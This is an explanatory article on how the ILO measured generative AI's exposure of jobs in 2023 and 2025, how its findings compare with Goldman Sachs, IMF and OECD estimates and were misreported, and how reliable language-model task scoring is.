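# How the ILO's findings on generative AI and jobs were received, cited and criticised

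## What the ILO measured and what it concluded

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that sets international labour standards and keeps employment statistics for most countries. In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the ILO published a global estimate of how many jobs generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) could affect. *Generative AI and jobs*, by the ILO researchers Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, predicted that the technology's "overwhelming effect" would be to augment occupations, not to automate them. An occupation is automated when a machine takes over most of its tasks, and augmented when a machine takes over some and a person still does the rest.

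Newspapers, governments and other international bodies took up the prediction, and the ILO revised the numbers behind it in May 2025. Both studies measure exposure, the degree to which AI could technically do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The researchers state explicitly in both papers that a high score is not a forecast that people will lose their jobs.

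### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a "bundle of tasks", a phrase that the ILO's researchers take from the economist David Autor. A secretary types letters, arranges meetings and receives visitors, and software may do one of these well and another not at all. Automating a task may therefore end a job or only change it, depending on how much the task matters to the job. The revised study, *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of bank tellers in the 1990s. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and needed more tellers, who now spent their time on advice and more complicated requests.

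To apply this idea, a researcher needs a list of tasks for each occupation, a judgement about each task, and a count of the people in each occupation. Most studies take their tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which requires assuming that a job in Laos or Kenya resembles the same job in the United States. The ILO used ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which labour force surveys in many countries already follow. ISCO-08 has 436 detailed occupations and lists 4 to 14 tasks for most of them, 3,123 in all. The lists are short and rather generic, but they connect directly to the ILO's own employment data.

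### How the 2023 study sorted occupations

The judgements came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) reproduce their instructions to the model in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the version of the 2023 study published later in a Polish economics journal. They told it to act as a specialist in skills and AI, showed it one task and the code of its occupation, and asked it to score the "potential automation of this task with GPT technology" as a single number between 0 and 1, with a short justification. They asked separately about high-income and low-income countries, found the answers too similar to be worth keeping apart, and used the high-income scores for the whole world.

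They also had GPT-4 write ten typical tasks for every occupation. These were vaguer than the official tasks and tended to score higher, so the researchers based their results on the official list.

For each occupation, they then calculated the mean of its task scores, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around that mean. They weighted every task equally because no survey records how workers across the world divide their time, so an office clerk's main daily duty counts as much as a chore that takes an hour a month.

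Two rules turn these numbers into labels:

- **Automation potential:** μ > 0.6 and μ − σ > 0.5
- **Augmentation potential:** μ < 0.4 and μ + σ > 0.5

The automation rule requires a high average score and little spread, so that even tasks well below the occupation's average score above the midpoint of the scale. The augmentation rule requires a low average but enough spread that some tasks stand out as easy to automate.

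For example, a hypothetical clerk has four tasks that score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives 0.63, which is above 0.5, so the clerk's job has automation potential.

Primary school teachers are harder to classify. Gmyrek and colleagues print GPT-4's scores for five of the ten official tasks: 0.60 for preparing lesson plans, 0.30 for instructing children, 0.15 for maintaining discipline, 0.25 for activities such as sports and excursions, and 0.15 for staff meetings. The mean is 0.29 and the standard deviation about 0.17, and their sum of 0.46 falls short of the augmentation threshold. This calculation uses a partial list and is not the ILO's own classification of teachers. Two of the missing tasks involve grading, which might well score higher. If both scored 0.7, and the other three 0.3,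 0.2 and 0.1, the sum for all ten tasks would rise to about 0.57 and the job would have augmentation potential.

The researchers inferred augmentation from the spread of a job's automation scores, without asking GPT-4 about it directly. They reasoned that a machine that takes the easy tasks leaves a person with the hard ones. That is plausible, but a tool can also help a worker in other ways. If every task in a job scored 0.45 because AI could do part of each, the scores would have no spread and the job would be labelled neither automation nor augmentation, though the worker might use AI all day.

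GPT-4 gave the teacher's lesson plans an automation score of 0.60, but its justification described assistance. It wrote that the technology could help to generate plans while the teacher's expertise would remain important. A middling score can evidently mean either that a machine could do half of the task or that it could help a person with all of it, and the formulas don't distinguish between the two.

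### The 2023 results

Gmyrek and colleagues called a task highly exposed if it scored above 0.75 and moderately exposed if it scored between 0.5 and 0.75. Clerical work was the most exposed, with about 24% of its tasks highly exposed and another 58% moderately exposed. In the other broad occupational groups, 1% to 4% of tasks were highly exposed and at most 25% were moderately exposed.

Turning occupations into numbers of workers took more estimation than the tidy percentages suggest. Only 59 countries, eight of them high-income, had employment data detailed enough to match all of the ISCO-08 occupations. For each income group the researchers averaged the shares of exposed jobs in these countries, weighting each country by its total employment:

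M = Σ (Wᵢ × Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the share of jobs in country i that carry a given label, and Wᵢ is that country's share of the income group's employment. They used these averages for countries that report only broader occupational groups, moving up one level of detail at a time until they had covered 189 countries. They advise reading the exact numbers as a sign of a general trend.

| Share of employment | Automation potential | Augmentation potential |
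|---|---|---|
| World | 2.3% | 13% |
| Women | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Men | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| Low-income countries | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| High-income countries | 5.5% | 13.4% |

The gap between women and men is widest in rich countries, where 7.8% of women's jobs and 2.9% of men's had automation potential. Clerical work accounts for much of this, since it is highly exposed and an important source of employment for women. It also helps explain the gap between rich and poor countries, because poor countries have few clerical jobs. Office employment normally grows as a country becomes richer, and has been a route into paid work for women. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that, with generative AI, some of those jobs might never be created in poor countries, a loss that would not appear in a count of existing jobs.

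The share of global employment that met the study's test for augmentation was between five and six times the share that met its test for automation. The headline is based on this ratio, but the augmentation share was only 13%, and most workers were in occupations that the study did not label. In *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response*, a brief for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, Adamoli, Berg and colleagues (2023) wrote more broadly that "most occupations" would be augmented.

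According to the ILO's announcement, carried in UN DESA's *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, generative AI's greatest impact would probably be on job quality, notably how intensely people work and how much autonomy they have. Augmentation does not necessarily make work better, because software that removes dull tasks can also set the pace of the remaining ones.

### The big unknown

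A group of occupations falls between the two labels, with fairly high average scores and a wide spread. Some of their tasks look ready for automation and others do not. The researchers called these occupations "the big unknown" and declined to predict which label would eventually fit them. Adamoli and colleagues describe the group as mainly professionals and technicians.

The size of the big unknown matters a great deal to the headline, and the ILO's researchers have published more than one figure for it. The 2023 paper's estimate was 8.6% of world employment, or 281 million workers, which Adamoli and colleagues repeated that year as "nearly 9%". In the journal version, Gmyrek and colleagues give 16.2%, or 553 million workers, but the accompanying chart still shows 9.1%, or 299 million. In the revised study, they give 16.2% as the 2023 result.

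Neither of the 2025 publications explains the change alongside the new number. Growth in the world workforce cannot account for it, because 281 million at 8.6% implies about 3.3 billion workers and 553 million at 16.2% implies about 3.4 billion. A misprint is also unlikely, since the higher percentage and the higher head count agree with each other. Most likely, the researchers changed the criteria for the group. The journal version gives exact formulas for automation and augmentation potential but describes the "big unknown" only in words, so more than one cut-off could fit the description. This is a guess, and the outdated chart could equally mean that the researchers only partly completed a revision.

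If the big unknown makes up 8.6% of world employment and AI eventually automated every job in it, automation would reach 10.9%, still below augmentation at 13%. If it makes up 16.2%, automation would reach 18.5% and overtake augmentation.

AI is unlikely to automate every job the researchers could not classify. If those jobs are 16.2% of the total, AI would have to automate about 83% of them and augment the rest for automation to equal augmentation overall. The claim that augmentation is the larger category is therefore fairly well supported on either figure, but the claim that it is the "overwhelming" effect is not, because on the higher figure the unclassified jobs outnumber those assigned to augmentation. In the abstract of the journal version, the researchers write more cautiously that the "primary impact" is likely to be augmentation.

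### The 2025 index

In May 2025 the ILO published a refined index, built with NASK, a Polish state research institute. The researchers used a survey of Polish workers and an expert review to correct the scores generated by language models. They also replaced the three old labels for occupations with four exposure gradients, from 1 (low) to 4 (highest), and two categories below them.

| Category | Rule | Example (μ, σ) |
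|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Translators and interpreters (0.59, 0.11) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Graphic and multimedia designers (0.49, 0.09) |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shop sales assistants (0.38, 0.16) |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4, outside the gradients | Lawyers (0.36, 0.09) |
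| Not exposed | All other occupations | Primary school teachers (0.26, 0.09) |

The rule for Gradient 4 is almost exactly the old rule for automation potential, and the rule for Gradient 1 is the old rule for augmentation potential. Gradients 2 and 3 cover the occupations in between, so none has to be classed as unknown. The invented clerk, at 0.70 and 0.07, would be in Gradient 4. Primary school teachers, now assessed on all their official tasks with new scores, count as not exposed.

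The spread of scores still determines whether some occupations count as exposed. Car, taxi and van drivers have a mean of only 0.28, but their scores vary so much (σ = 0.23) that the sum of the mean and σ just passes 0.5, which places them in Gradient 1 and counts them as exposed. Telecommunications engineering technicians have a much higher mean of 0.45 but do not count as exposed, because their scores hardly vary (σ = 0.04) and the sum is 0.49.

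The average score across all occupations barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, but clerical scores fell. Gmyrek and colleagues now think GPT-4's ratings of up to 0.9 for tasks like taking minutes and scheduling appointments were too optimistic, since two years of experience had shown how much human effort such tasks still need. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations, as models became able to process images and sound and carry out multi-step tasks. Most of the 13 occupations in Gradient 4 are clerical, but they also include financial analysts and web developers.

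About a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, and 3.3% are in Gradient 4. Exposure still differs by sex and income. Gradient 4 holds 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's worldwide, compared with 9.6% and 3.5% in high-income countries. The four gradients together cover from 11% of employment in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones.

It is less clear whether exposure fell between the two studies. Gmyrek and colleagues report that Gradients 1 to 3 cover 20.5% of employment, about nine percentage points less than the 2023 total for "augmentation" and "the big unknown". That comparison uses the 16.2% figure. With the 8.6% that the ILO originally published, the 2023 total is 21.6% and the drop is about one point. The larger drop may mostly reflect the unexplained change in the earlier number.

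The main claim also changed. In the revised study, the most likely impact of generative AI is the "transformation" of jobs rather than their "augmentation", and the new word also appeared in the headline of UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). "Augmentation" suggested that workers would keep their jobs and do them with better tools. "Transformation" is less reassuring because it covers both a job that becomes more interesting and one that loses its easier tasks, leaving the worker to deal only with difficult customers.

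Gmyrek and colleagues argue that the mixture of tasks in most occupations acts as a buffer against full automation, but not that it protects the number of jobs. If software took over 30% of the work in an office of ten clerks, and the total amount of work stayed the same, seven clerks could do the rest, even though no occupation had been fully automated. They warn that even partial automation could reduce demand for workers in the higher gradients, unless employers and governments help add new tasks to these jobs. They add that in some cases the remaining tasks may not make up a job that anyone would want or could sustain.

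## How the finding was used, and how it compares with larger estimates

People who quoted the ILO's figures often set them beside larger ones. The ILO's 2023 figure for automation was 2.3% of employment, or about 75 million jobs. In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. That July, *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), a chapter of the OECD's annual Employment Outlook, put 27% of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation. In January 2024, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that almost 40% of the world's jobs were exposed to AI.

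These numbers make the ILO look like the lone optimist, but the four studies counted different things.

| Study | Technology | Unit | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues, ILO | Generative AI | Whole jobs | High average task score, little spread | 189 countries |
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | Generative AI | Tasks, added up into full-time jobs | Tasks up to difficulty 4 of 7, in 13 kinds of activity | World, extrapolated from the US and Europe |
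| Cazzaniga and colleagues, IMF | All AI | Whole jobs | Occupation above the median for exposure | 142 countries |
| Green, OECD | AI, robots and other automation | Whole jobs | Top quarter of occupations by risk | OECD countries with data |

### What the 300 million counts

Hatzius and colleagues started from O*NET, which sorts work into 39 general activities, and judged that generative AI could automate 13 of them, including processing information, scheduling and administration. O*NET also rates the difficulty of each activity on a seven-point scale, and they assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4. For example, working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4, while analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is a 6. They excluded jobs done largely outdoors or by hand. For every other occupation, they calculated the share of the workload that AI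 could replace, giving more weight to important and complex tasks.

About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, and in most of those AI could replace between a quarter and a half of the work. This came to a quarter of all work in the US, with a similar result for the euro area. The economists then adjusted for each country's mix of industries, assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies, and estimated that AI could replace 18% of work worldwide.

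The 300 million figure is that share of work converted into full-time jobs. If four office managers could each hand a quarter of their work to software, Goldman's method would add up the quarters and count one full-time job as exposed. A count of whole jobs, like the ILO's, would include none of them, because each manager would still have three-quarters of a job to do. The two estimates can both be right because they measure different things. Goldman's measures how much labour employers might save, which the bank needed to estimate the effect on economic growth. The ILO's measures how many people hold a job that software might take over almost entirely.

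The two organisations also seem to have used different totals for the world's work. If 300 million is 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion full-time jobs, roughly half the 3.3 billion workers implied by the ILO's figures. The bank may have covered fewer countries, or the conversion to full-time jobs may have reduced its total. 18% of the ILO's total would be about 600 million.

### Goldman Sachs also expected most jobs to survive

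The bank's economists wrote that most jobs were "more likely to be complemented rather than substituted by AI", five months before the ILO published a similar conclusion. To illustrate this, they sorted US jobs by the share of tasks that AI could automate. They assumed that AI would probably replace workers if that share was at least half, probably assist them if it was 10% to 49%, and make little difference if it was below 10%. On these assumptions, AI would substitute for 7% of current US employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

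Goldman's 7% for substituted jobs is the closest counterpart to the ILO's automation potential, which covers a little over 5% of employment in high-income countries. The two figures are close, although the rules behind them differ. The gap is wider for jobs that AI could complement. Goldman counted nine complemented jobs for every substituted one, while the ILO's figures for high-income countries give about two and a half jobs with augmentation potential for every one with automation potential. Much of that difference arises because Goldman counted a job as complemented even if only a tenth of its tasks were exposed.

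The two studies therefore differ largely in emphasis. Goldman's summary led with the exposed work, and the ILO's with augmentation. A newspaper could have used the bank's own figures to report good news for nine workers in ten.

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive, and estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. In support, they cited research by Autor and others, which found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also cited evidence that technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles since the 1980s, so the immediate effect on demand for labour could be negative. Their estimate of exposed US work ranged from about 15% to 35%, depending on how capable AI became and whether it worked together with robots. They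 considered the findings too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts.

Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* keeps the same unit, estimating that AI can automate about 25% of tasks in advanced economies and 10–20% of work in emerging ones. It puts the boost to US growth at only 0.4 percentage points by 2034. The March 2023 study had estimated that annual US productivity growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points over the ten years after widespread adoption. The two estimates use different measures and periods, but they show that the share of exposed tasks is a weak guide to the economic effect.

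### The IMF's 40%

Cazzaniga and colleagues used a 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that measures how far ten applications of AI overlap with 52 human abilities. The index gives more weight to the abilities that matter most in each occupation. It predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general, despite the "Gen-AI" in the note's title.

The IMF counts an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition, and the IMF's 40% is the share of the world's workers in that half. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking of occupations would stay the same and so would the 40%. The IMF economists acknowledge that the index is only relative, but "40% of jobs exposed" sounds like an absolute quantity, and readers can easily compare it with the ILO's 2.3% and conclude that the IMF found seventeen times as much danger.

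They then adjusted for complementarity, which is how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them, given the setting of their job. Pizzinelli and other researchers developed the measure in 2023, using O*NET data on skills and working conditions, including how serious a mistake would be. AI can read and summarise legal documents, so judges are highly exposed. But few societies would let a machine issue rulings unsupervised, so AI is more likely to help judges than to replace them. Clerical workers are also highly exposed and have much less of this protection.

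| Share of employment | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% |

Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but AI seems likely to complement a smaller share of them, at 31% in low-income countries compared with 40% in emerging economies and 45% in advanced ones.

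This idea of augmentation differs from the ILO's, which depends on whether a job contains some tasks that AI does badly. For example, the IMF economists count lawyers as highly exposed but well protected, while the ILO's 2025 index gives them only minimal exposure. Both methods, though, put clerical workers among those most at risk.

The IMF's approach considers what employers and the public would accept, which a list of tasks leaves out, but it depends more on judgement. Cazzaniga and colleagues point out that people in a poor country with few doctors might welcome medical consultations with an AI system, so a doctor's protection could vary from place to place. They add that workers in protected jobs could still lose out if they lacked the skills to use AI, or if higher productivity meant employers needed fewer of them.

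### The OECD's 27%

The OECD's figure comes from a study by Lassébie and Quintini, who asked AI experts in 2021 how easily technology could automate about 100 skills and abilities. They combined the answers into a risk score for each occupation. The experts considered robots and other machinery as well as AI, and gave their answers before ChatGPT existed.

Green defines the occupations at highest risk as the top quarter, so a figure near 25% of employment was likely whatever the experts said. When RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported the 27%, it instead defined them as jobs that use more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that experts consider easy to automate. That sounds like a fixed standard that a job could meet or fail regardless of how other jobs score, which makes the percentage seem more informative than it is.

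The ranking of occupations is also close to the reverse of the ILO's. Construction, farming and production work are among the most at risk, and management is among the least. Green explains that highly skilled workers are the most exposed to recent progress in AI but still do many things that no technology can automate. The 27% therefore provides very little information about generative AI and cannot confirm or refute the ILO's estimate.

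### Who relied on the ILO's work

The IMF economists cite the ILO's 2023 study twice, once as evidence that emerging economies are less exposed than advanced ones, and once as an example of an attempt to separate augmentation from replacement using tasks alone, an approach they hoped to improve on. They took their employment figures for 142 countries from the ILO's database but did not use the ILO's scores.

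The two bodies both found that exposure rises with national income, but both counted workers with ILO statistics, and much of the result follows from rich countries having more office jobs. Their agreement about clerical work is stronger evidence because they used separate methods to score exposure.

Green's chapter discusses Goldman's estimate but not the ILO's, which appeared a month after the chapter. The OECD and ILO studies ran in parallel, and neither can count as support for the other.

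Janine Berg of the ILO presented the work of Gmyrek and colleagues at an IMF forum in November 2024, and the first slide after the title read "Exposure ≠ Impact".

### From study to headline

The finding's meaning began to shift within the UN system. The ILO's August 2023 announcement predicted an impact on job quality, which could be good or bad, but the UN's economic department carried the announcement under a title describing AI as more likely to "improve" job quality.

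The opposite error occurred in 2025, when UN News began its headline with "AI threatens one in four jobs" and mentioned transformation only afterwards. One in four is the share of workers in all four exposure gradients combined, and only 3.3% are in the highest. Readers who remembered the 2.3% figure from 2023 might have thought the danger had risen tenfold in under two years, but the comparable figure had risen by one percentage point.

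*Artificial intelligence*, an article in the French institute's online magazine Polytechnique Insights, avoided both mistakes by printing the two 2023 results together. It reported that 427 million jobs could change and 75 million could be automated, and that the potential for change was much greater but the risk of automation was "very real". In slides from September 2025, Berg summarised the findings of Gmyrek and colleagues similarly, saying that more jobs would be transformed than made redundant and that the way the process was managed would determine whether the effect was positive or negative.

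### India's Economic Survey

India's government publishes an Economic Survey shortly before each annual budget. Government economists wrote in the 2024–25 survey's chapter on AI and employment, *Labour in the AI Era*, that by the ILO's estimate nearly 75 million jobs worldwide were "at complete risk of automation due to AI".

The Indian economists cited Berg's October 2024 blog post, *Minimizing the negative effects of AI-induced technological unemployment*, which does say that 75 million jobs were "at risk of automation because of high exposure" to generative AI. The economists added the word "complete". They may have meant that AI could do nearly all the tasks in these jobs, which would be a fair description of the ILO's category, but most readers would take it to mean that the jobs would almost certainly disappear.

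The Survey also left out Berg's surrounding argument. Berg's post predicted "relatively small employment losses", concentrated among clerical workers, and said that most jobs would not vanish. It used the 75 million to argue for helping the people affected, with examples such as the American telephone operators whose numbers fell by 80% after exchanges became automatic. Operators who lost their jobs were more likely than their peers to be unemployed, and any new job was likely to pay less. The Survey's passage on international estimates gives the 75 million but not the much larger number of jobs with augmentation potential, although the chapter later discusses ways AI could assist workers.

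The next paragraph introduces Goldman's figure of 300 million as part of "a similar picture" from private firms. It describes the figure as full-time jobs and drops the word "equivalent", so two different units look like low and high estimates of the same thing.

The Survey also misreports the IMF, attributing to it a warning that AI could displace workers "notably" in emerging and developing economies. Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that advanced economies were at greater risk, and that poorer countries might see less disruption at first but were less prepared to benefit. The Survey's economists evidently merged the warning about preparedness with the one about displacement. A paragraph later, they correctly say that the IMF expects a smaller impact in emerging economies.

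News reports moved further from the source and, within four months, were presenting its estimate of technical exposure as a forecast of job losses. *Economic Survey 2024-2025*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that 75 million jobs "could be displaced". *Economic Survey*, on the Indian news site The Secretariat, described them as "replaced by AI" and gave Goldman's number as another estimate of "that figure".

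The Indian economists had a reason to lean towards the alarming reading. India needs to create about 7.85 million jobs outside farming every year until 2030, and many of its IT workers do routine service work that AI could take over. The economists argued openly that policymakers should "rather overestimate the uncertainties and be overprepared" than face the consequences of complacency. That is a defensible approach to policy, but it does not justify changing what a source found. They were more careful in the chapter's conclusion, where the Economic Survey warns that estimates of AI's effect on jobs "may be well above what might actually materialise".

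The following year's Economic Survey chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, opens with studies of actual employment, which its writers believed had tempered the more extreme predictions. They still advised caution, partly because foreign companies might no longer need Indian firms to do their IT work.

### Disruption before benefits

The ILO's early results showed that jobs with augmentation potential far outnumbered those with automation potential in poorer countries, which seemed fairly reassuring. But people can only benefit from an AI tool if they have the means to use it, so Gmyrek and World Bank economist Winkler checked which workers in Latin America used a computer in their jobs.

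In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, an interview for the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), an ILO researcher explained that nearly half of the occupations that could benefit from augmentation did not involve using a computer. Most workers in jobs at risk of automation did use one. A shortage of computers and internet connections would therefore limit the gains without offering much protection against the losses, and the losses could come first.

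The jobs at risk in Latin America are also relatively good ones. Berg describes them as formal, salaried positions in cities, often in banking, insurance or the public sector, and says educated women are more likely to hold them. Because so much work in the region is informal, someone who loses one of these jobs may struggle to find another as good.

In 2026 the ILO and the World Bank extended the argument to 135 countries in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a paper for the World Bank's World Development Report. It focuses on disruption reaching poorer countries before the gains do. The 2023 ratio of augmentation to automation did not account for timing. Augmentation, the larger category, could happen more slowly than automation, and might not happen at all in places without the necessary equipment.

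## Can a language model score jobs reliably?

To check the scores behind the ILO's 2023 estimate, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 score five tasks 100 times each. The standard deviation for each task was at most 0.05, so GPT-4 gave nearly the same score every time for those five tasks. The test could not show whether the scores were correct or whether another model would give similar ones.

Random variation of this size matters little. If an occupation has ten tasks with independent errors of 0.05, the error in its mean score is 0.05/√10, or about 0.016. An error that all the tasks share is more serious, because averaging cannot remove it.

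### Same tasks, different models

Most research on this problem uses a scoring guide, or rubric, that Eloundou and others published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study led by a team at OpenAI. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a task counts as exposed if a worker with a language model could finish it in half the time or less, without lowering the quality. A rater, human or machine, gives each task one of four labels:

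- **E0:** AI would not save that much time.
- **E1:** A language model alone would.
- **E2:** A language model would, but only with further software built around it.
- **E3:** A language model would, but only if it could also process images.

Researchers usually count E1 as 1, E2 and E3 as 0.5 and E0 as 0, and average these values over an occupation's O*NET tasks. A job with one task in E1, one in E2 and two in E0 scores 0.375. Unlike the ILO's labels, the score doesn't distinguish between automating a task and helping someone do it faster.

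In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied this rubric to identical tasks with three frontier models, which *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) lists as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold gap.

The choice of model also changed the apparent effect of AI on employment. Yin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how employment changed over time in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold in size between models. For counties, it was significantly negative with one model and positive but insignificant with another. Yin's later opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), described this as one model predicting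 job losses and another predicting gains. That overstates the contrast, since the positive estimate could easily have arisen by chance.

Accounts of the study describe the gap between models differently. Northwestern University's article *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that, depending on the model, AI could affect 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and 3% to 51% of occupations are at high risk. Some accounts attribute a range of 2.7% to 51.5% to a May 2026 column on the policy site VoxEU. This is probably the share of high-risk occupations before rounding. The IZA piece seems to be mistaken in describing 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", because 51 divided by 14 gives the 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure. Some accounts count four models because they include the original GPT-4.

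Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found a similar problem with the level of the scores but much more agreement about their order. In an updated version of the paper, they had nine models rate 44 general work activities, taken from a British survey of workers, in each of 25 broad occupational groups. They lowered the required time saving to 25% and asked for the probability of each of the four labels instead of a single choice. They weighted the activities by how important workers said each one was.

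The share of British jobs scored as highly exposed (above 0.5) ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. But the models ranked jobs by exposure in a broadly similar order. The correlation between any two models' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Henseke and colleagues also measured how much different changes disturbed the order, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Repeating the same question to the same model gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Small changes to the prompt gave 0.85. Switching between versions of Google's model gave 0.75, about the same as switching to another company's model. The ILO's test used 100 repetitions, so it covered only the source of variation that disturbed the order least.

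Yin, quoted by Northwestern University, found that the models' rankings "barely correlate", which is harder to explain. The answer format may be part of the reason. When Henseke and colleagues went back to asking for a single label, the results correlated at 0.57 with the same model's other ratings, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The British activities are also very broad, and it is easy to judge that AI is better at writing than at lifting. Accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rated as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 did not, are harder to rank.

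Language models can agree closely on some questions. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses its own rubric to rate whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The main model's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of two other models, and the three averages were 29, 29 and 33 out of 100.

### Checking the scores against evidence

Models can agree on a job's score and still be wrong. Henseke and colleagues point out that models learn from much of the same writing about AI and jobs, so they could all repeat the same mistake, and adding more models would not reveal it.

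One way to check the scores is to see whether people in high-scoring jobs use AI. In the British survey, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, 47% of workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs reported using AI software in early 2024, compared with 7% in the least exposed fifth. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use between occupations and tasks in the United States.

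The scores may also reflect how much of a job is cognitive work more than how exposed it is to AI. In a working paper, Rai argues that the GPT-4 scores from Eloundou's study largely capture cognitive work, and that the Felten index behind the IMF's 40% does too.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that governments should not rely on a model's unsupported opinion. They tested Eloundou's rubric, updated for the AI systems of 2026, on all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. When the models were given no evidence, changing only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, altered more than 20% of the labels. Giving the models relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about working conditions reduced that figure to below 1.6%.

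Stable answers can still be wrong, so the researchers looked at 200 cases in which evidence had changed the label. Five people compared the two labels without knowing which was which, and the majority preferred the evidence-based one in 70% of cases. This support is weaker than it appears, because all five had co-written the paper or belonged to its authors' research group, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

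The same team was more cautious in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026). They ran seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the same O*NET tasks, with and without evidence. Adding evidence reduced the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million, but did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the project had validated the labels.

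They found that the biggest difference from the 2023 scores came from how much credit to give tasks labelled E2 or E3, which AI could speed up only with extra software or image processing, rather than from what AI could do. Eloundou's rubric gives these tasks half credit, and the table shows the results with other weightings.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | US workers above 0.5, 2023 scores | US workers above 0.5, new scores with evidence |
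|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The table shows the new scores that the researchers did not adjust to match people's use of the chatbot Claude. With no credit, these scores give more than twice as many exposed workers as the 2023 scores, and with full credit they give far fewer. Which count is correct depends on whether someone wants to know about current tools or future ones, so further research on AI cannot settle it.

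### What this means for the ILO's scores

None of these teams tested the ILO's prompt on the ILO's tasks.

| Study | What the model judged | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2023 | "Potential automation", from 0 to 1 | 3,123 ISCO-08 tasks |
| Yin and colleagues | Half the time saved, four labels | O*NET |
| Henseke and colleagues | A quarter of the time saved, probabilities of four labels | 44 British survey activities in 25 occupational groups |
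| Mouchel and colleagues, May 2026 | Half the time saved, four labels, updated for 2026 | O*NET |
| Mouchel and colleagues, November 2026 | Half the time saved, four labels, updated for 2026 | O*NET |

The 3.6-fold gap should not be applied directly to the ILO's figures, because Yin and colleagues used a rubric that forces a model to choose between labels. A small difference in judgement can move a task from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1. On the ILO's continuous scale, the same difference might only change a score from 0.45 to 0.55.

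*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), the closest match to the ILO's question, used eight models to score the automation potential of tasks in job advertisements from 0 to 1. The level of the scores also varied between these models, and the study used the average of all eight. The ILO's ranking of occupations would therefore probably stay much the same if a different model did the scoring, but its percentages would not.

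The ILO's percentages are sensitive to small differences in scoring because its categories have fixed cut-offs. In the 2025 index, shop sales assistants have a mean score of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which puts them in the lowest exposure gradient. If another model scored all their tasks 0.05 lower, the occupation would no longer count as exposed, while scores 0.05 higher would move it up a gradient and, under the 2023 rules, remove the label "augmentation potential". Data entry clerks, at 0.70, would stay in the top gradient unless their score fell by more than 0.10. The average scores of the nine models in the British study differed by as much as 0.17.

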